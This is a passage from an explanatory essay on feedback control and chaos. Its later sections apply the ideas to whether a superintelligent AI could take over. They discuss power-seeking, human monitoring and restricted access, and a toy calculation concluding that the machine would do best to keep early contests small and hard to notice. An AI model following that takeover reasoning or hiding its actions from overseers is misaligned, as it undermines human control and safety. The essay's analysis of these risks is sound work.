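| 1 | 0.5 mm | 0.5 mm |
| 2 | 2.5 mm | 0.5 mm |
| 4 | 6.25 cm | 0.5 mm |
| 10 | About 1 km | 0.5 mm |
| 100 | Far larger than the observable universe | 0.5 mm |

Forecasting the uncorrected position to within 0.5 mm after 100 steps would require measuring the starting position to about $10^{-70}$ mm. An atomic nucleus is about $10^{-12}$ mm across. The machine with feedback needs nothing more precise than a good ruler and a magnifying glass.

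The machine can also manage with a rough model. If it estimates the growth factor as $g$ and pushes back by $g$ times the measured deviation, old deviations die away as long as $g$ is between 4 and 6. With a $g$ of 4.5, the object stays within 0.9 mm. But if the machine were wrong about the direction of its push, deviations would grow tenfold at each step, compared with fivefold if it didn't push at all. So it needs some causal knowledge, but only of what its own push will do in the next step.

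### How much information steering takes

The data-rate theorem gives the least information a controller needs. If deviations grow by a factor of $a$ at each step, the controller has to receive more than $\log_2 a$ bits per step. For fivefold growth this is $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits.

*Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009) explains this as a balance between growing uncertainty and incoming information. Each step makes the range of places where the object could be five times as wide. A two-bit message can divide that range into only four parts, so the remaining range still grows by a quarter at each step and is almost 90 times as wide after twenty steps. A three-bit message can divide it into eight parts, so the remaining range shrinks at each step.

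*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) shows that if deviations grow fivefold at each step, a controller that receives one message per step needs six possible messages to keep the system stable. This holds even when random disturbances have no fixed maximum size. Five messages would offset the growth, but each new disturbance would still widen the range of possible deviations. If deviations grow by less than a factor of two per step, as they do in many real systems, one yes-or-no answer per step is enough.

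When a system can drift in several independent directions, the requirements add up. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, give the condition as

$$R > \sum_i \log_2 |\eta_i|,$$

where $R$ is the number of bits per step and each $\eta_i$ is the growth factor in one of the unstable directions. A system with thousands of unstable directions could therefore need a great deal of data, although nothing like a full description of its state.

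Forecasting requires information at the same rate as control. In the fivefold system, each extra step of foresight requires 2.3 more bits of precision in the first measurement, so a forecast 100 steps ahead requires about 232 extra bits in that measurement. The controller needs the same number of bits but can collect them a few at a time, which ordinary instruments can do.

These formulas apply to linear systems, in which doubling a deviation doubles its effect. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) notes that in nonlinear systems, holding the state near one point, keeping it inside a region and bringing it back from anywhere are fundamentally different problems. We therefore can't use the theorem to calculate how many bits it would take to steer an economy.

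### Using chaos to steer

Around 1950, von Neumann predicted that people would control unstable processes with small, well-placed pushes. The physicist Freeman Dyson called this a mistake in lectures in 1985, arguing that a small disturbance to a chaotic motion leads only to another chaotic motion. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* (Dubé and Després, 2000) describes Dyson's view as the accepted wisdom until 1990, when Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method that vindicated von Neumann.

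A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many repeating patterns. All are unstable, so the system never stays in one for long, but it keeps passing close to each. A controller picks a pattern, waits until the system comes near it, then makes small corrections to keep it there.

The earlier example of chaos, the rule that replaces $x$ with $4x(1-x)$, shows how this works. If $x$ is exactly 0.75, it stays there, but any small deviation doubles at each step. Suppose a controller can slightly change the 4.

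1. It waits until $x$ happens to land within 0.01 of 0.75, which takes about 70 steps on average.
2. Say that $x$ lands on 0.76. Left alone, it would go to 0.7296, about twice as far away on the other side. The controller changes the 4 to 4.107 for one step, and $x$ goes to 0.7491 instead.
3. The next correction is much smaller. The controller uses 3.99, and $x$ comes within about 0.0001 of 0.75.

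From then on, tiny corrections are enough. If the controller were limited to pushes a tenth as large, $x$ would take about ten times as long to come close enough.

Chaos helps the controller because it brings the system near many different patterns. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) points out that if a system had settled into a stable cycle, equally small pushes would shift that cycle only slightly. The method has worked in the laboratory on a vibrating magnetic ribbon, a laser, a loop of heated fluid and an oscillating chemical reaction. It doesn't always require the system's equations. Dubé and Després explain that in one simple version, the experimenter can adjust the strength of the correction until the system settles. But the controller can only choose among patterns that the system already contains.

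### Simulated attempts to control the weather

The state of Lorenz's 1963 weather model circles around one of two "wings" and switches between them at irregular times. In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) tried to keep a simulation of the model in one wing. Their controller received only noisy measurements of the state. It repeatedly ran three forecasts from slightly different starting states. If any forecast switched wings, the controller nudged the system based on the difference between a forecast that switched and one that didn't.

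Nudges about 3 percent as large as the typical measurement error could keep the system in its wing for 8,000 time steps, or more than 100 loops, even though the controller forecast only four loops ahead. It rarely succeeded when it forecast less than two and a half loops ahead, and nudges in random directions were ineffective. *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) used small nudges to avoid extreme events in a larger model that the controller could only partly observe.

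Weather services already use measurements to bring their computer models closer to the real atmosphere. RIKEN's *Taming the Butterfly* (2026) describes Takemasa Miyoshi's argument that controlling chaos is the mathematical counterpart of this process. The idea is to use small interventions to bring the real atmosphere closer to a chosen simulation, such as one in which a typhoon does no damage.

A more realistic test shows how hard that would be. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) simulated a cyclone and let a controller remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air once an hour for three days. Each decision relied on a forecast only one hour ahead. The storm weakened in five of the six settings, all but the one with the smallest interventions. The controller could act on less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time,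 whereas cooling the ocean needed about 100,000 in an earlier study. But it had to cut evaporation there by roughly 25 to 50 percent, move quickly from place to place, and measure wind, temperature and humidity every 10 kilometres. Sawada and colleagues don't claim that anyone could do this to a real storm.

Controlling one part of a connected system is also harder than controlling all of it. Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, simulated 100 cases of a chaotic system in which the controller tried to make a small patch follow a chosen course. Strong enough controls spread over the whole area kept the system on course. The same controls inside the patch alone worked only briefly, because errors flowed in from outside. Sawada estimates that control lasts for a time of about

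$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{(\gamma+\lambda)\,e_{\text{in}}}{b\,e_{\text{out}}}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is how strongly the controller suppresses errors in the patch, $\lambda$ is how fast errors grow outside it, and $b$ is how strongly the outside affects the inside. The two $e$ terms are the initial differences from the chosen course inside and outside the patch. Like the prediction horizon, this time grows only logarithmically, so making the controller many times stronger extends it only a little.

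The formula assumes the controller sticks to one course. A controller that kept changing course to fit events outside the patch should be able to last longer, but it would have to give up control over exactly what happened inside.

### Lost access and opponents

Feedback stops working when the controller loses contact. In the fivefold system, each missed measurement multiplies the squared error by 25. Minero and colleagues' results imply that if more than one measurement in 25 gets lost at random, the average squared error grows without limit, however precise the others are.

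A reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* concluded that if chaos in people's minds means a weakly superhuman machine has to keep intervening to hold its influence, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to free someone from it. The persuasion experiments partly fit this, since most of the effect of one conversation had faded ten months later. But many people would find it hard to stay away from an assistant they use for work.

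An opponent can do more damage than a lost signal. Suppose a second machine, just as capable, tries to hold the same object 10 mm to the right of the first machine's point. Either machine would succeed alone, but if each makes its usual correction without allowing for the other, the total correction is twice what it should be and both lose control. Starting at the first machine's point, the object moves to 10 mm right of it, then 40 mm left, then 210 mm right.

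However, the second machine wins if it always pushes last. Another reader of the same essay argued that opponents with faster feedback can cancel out an intruder's influence with much less intelligence, especially if they also randomise some of their decisions. This would help people only where they can react faster than the machine. A government may react to a new factory before the machine finishes building it, but in a computer network the machine would have the faster feedback.

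The strength of the push matters too. If a machine can push by at most 4 mm, it can't recover from a deviation of more than 1 mm, because the deviation grows by more than the push can remove. A better model or measurement might have kept the deviation below 1 mm, but neither would help once it has passed that limit.

### What a controller has to know

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated a general limit on control that he called the law of requisite variety. Suppose a controller faces 12 possible disturbances and has 3 responses, and that under any single response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then even the best controller can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below $12/3 = 4$. To guarantee a single outcome, it would need at least 12 responses.

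The condition about different outcomes often fails, so a machine would not necessarily need an enormous range of actions to control a society, even though people can do so many different things. One roof protects a house from rain, snow and hail, and a locked door stops visitors whatever their reasons for coming. A controller needs separate responses only for disturbances that would otherwise lead to outcomes it has to avoid.

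In *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (1970), Roger Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as good if it made the outcome as predictable as possible. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators always responds in the same way to the same state of the system, and they called this matching of responses to states a "model". Their theorem is much weaker than the claim people often cite it to prove, that nothing can control a system without understanding it.

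By that standard, a thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees has a model of the house, though it contains no information about walls, windows or weather. A regulator that always does the same thing can also count as having a model, if that works best. The theorem assumes that the regulator can see the system's state directly, so it doesn't need to infer or remember anything. The theorem also measures success by how predictable the outcome is, so a regulator that produced the same bad outcome every time would score perfectly.

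John Wentworth proposed a stronger version in 2021, in which the regulator has to summarise its observations before it learns which task it will face. The smallest summary that still allows the best performance on every task contains the probabilities of the system's possible states, which is much closer to what people normally mean by a model. This agrees with Richens and colleagues, who found that agents must have a world model if they can reach a wide range of distant goals. A machine can do one narrow job with as little understanding as a thermostat has, but it would have to know a lot about how events work to steer many kinds of them.

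### Plans that need little foresight

Good planners often arrange things so that they have little to predict. Professional pinball players keep the ball out of the chaotic part of the table by catching it with the flippers, then aiming for a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. Heninger suspects that designers make some ramps release extra balls after repeated use to bring the chaos back. Human opponents could similarly try to make a situation less predictable for a machine that was doing too well in it.

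Another strategy is to keep options open. Money, computing power, allies and spare copies of itself are useful in many possible futures, so a planner can gather them before it knows what will happen. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) that in many simple environments, the best strategy for most possible goals is one that preserves more options. This shows why an agent might want power without a detailed forecast of how it would use it. However, the proof concerns perfect strategies for goals picked more or less at random, so it doesn't show that any particular AI will behave this way.

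A planner can also make its surroundings more regular. Engineers lay railway tracks so that nobody has to steer a train, and farmers irrigate fields so that the harvest depends less on rain. Sometimes this takes no measurement. A rigid pendulum stood on end normally falls over, but it will stay upright if its pivot shakes up and down fast enough. A machine that controlled an organisation could make people easier to predict by giving them fixed rules and few choices, although they might well resist.

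A chess engine doesn't need to predict its opponent's moves because it looks for a move that leaves it well placed even after the best reply it can find. A weaker reply usually leaves it in a better position still. The engine searches again from the new position after each reply, so wrong guesses about earlier moves don't build up. This works because the rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board. In a war or a political struggle, the opponent may make an important move that the planner never considered.

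### Whether better steering would be enough to take over

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would defeat humanity in a conflict. To win, it would only have to be much better than people at finding plans that work. They think people couldn't predict how it would win, any more than the Aztecs could have guessed what Spanish guns would do. A machine without a body could start by earning or stealing money and getting people to work for it, and later build its own equipment.

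A reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that when clever people don't get what they want, it is often because others who are nearly as clever can stop them. That protection might not hold against something far more capable than everybody else.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this line of argument focuses on intelligence when it should focus on power, "the ability to modify one's environment" (quoted by AI Futures Project). People today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago, but can do vastly more because they have better tools and institutions. Intelligence alone doesn't give a machine factories, bank accounts or legal authority, and people can decide how much of these to hand over. Narayanan and Kapoor favour audits, monitoring and giving each system only the access it needs. In the fivefold system, intelligence improves the measurements and the model, but resources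 determine how large a push the machine can make.

AI Futures Project replies to their related complaint that intelligence is too vague to measure on a single scale. It cites a partly joking 2017 paper that uses the same reasoning to "prove" that no machine could be larger than a person, because size could mean height, weight or volume. That conclusion is false, since a jumbo jet is larger than a person. This answers the complaint about measurement well, but it doesn't address the argument about power.

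Its reply about access is more relevant. It predicts that the most eager users, rather than the most careful, will determine how fast AI spreads, and it identifies AI companies, governments and armed forces as the most important users. It cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million in US defence contracts with four AI companies. These figures show that institutions can adopt AI quickly, but not that they are giving it authority, because an official who asks a chatbot for advice can still ignore the advice. But an AI that writes the software or drafts the orders may have a lot of influence without formal authority.

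AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and restricted access are valuable while AI is close to the human level, partly because they buy time. It doubts that these measures would work against a superintelligent adversary. It compares the problem to defending against a national intelligence service, which requires agencies to make sure that their own staff are loyal as well as use good passwords.

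A toy calculation shows how skill and resources trade off. Suppose that a machine and its human opponents fight a series of contests, each for one unit of resources, until one side has everything. The machine starts with 10 units and the people with 1,000. If the machine wins each contest with probability $p$, its chance of taking everything is

$$\frac{1-r^{10}}{1-r^{1010}}, \quad \text{where } r = \frac{1-p}{p} \text{ and } p \neq 0.5.$$

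If people have a hundred times the machine's resources and the two sides are evenly matched in each contest, the machine has about a 1 percent chance of winning overall. If it wins 55 percent of the contests, that chance rises to about 87 percent. A small edge can decide the outcome when a machine can use it many times and survive any single loss.

Suppose people notice the danger early and can force the machine to risk 10 units in every contest. Losing the first contest would finish it, so its chance of success falls from 87 percent to 18 percent. But if the machine is good enough to win 90 percent of contests, its chance is still about 89 percent.

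Real conflicts are messier than this, and people might be able to switch the machine off without a contest. Still, the calculation supports part of each side's case. If the machine is only somewhat better than people, resources and institutions can protect them, provided people act while it is still weak. If it is much better, people would need to keep it out of such contests. In either case, the machine would do best to keep its early contests small and hard to notice.
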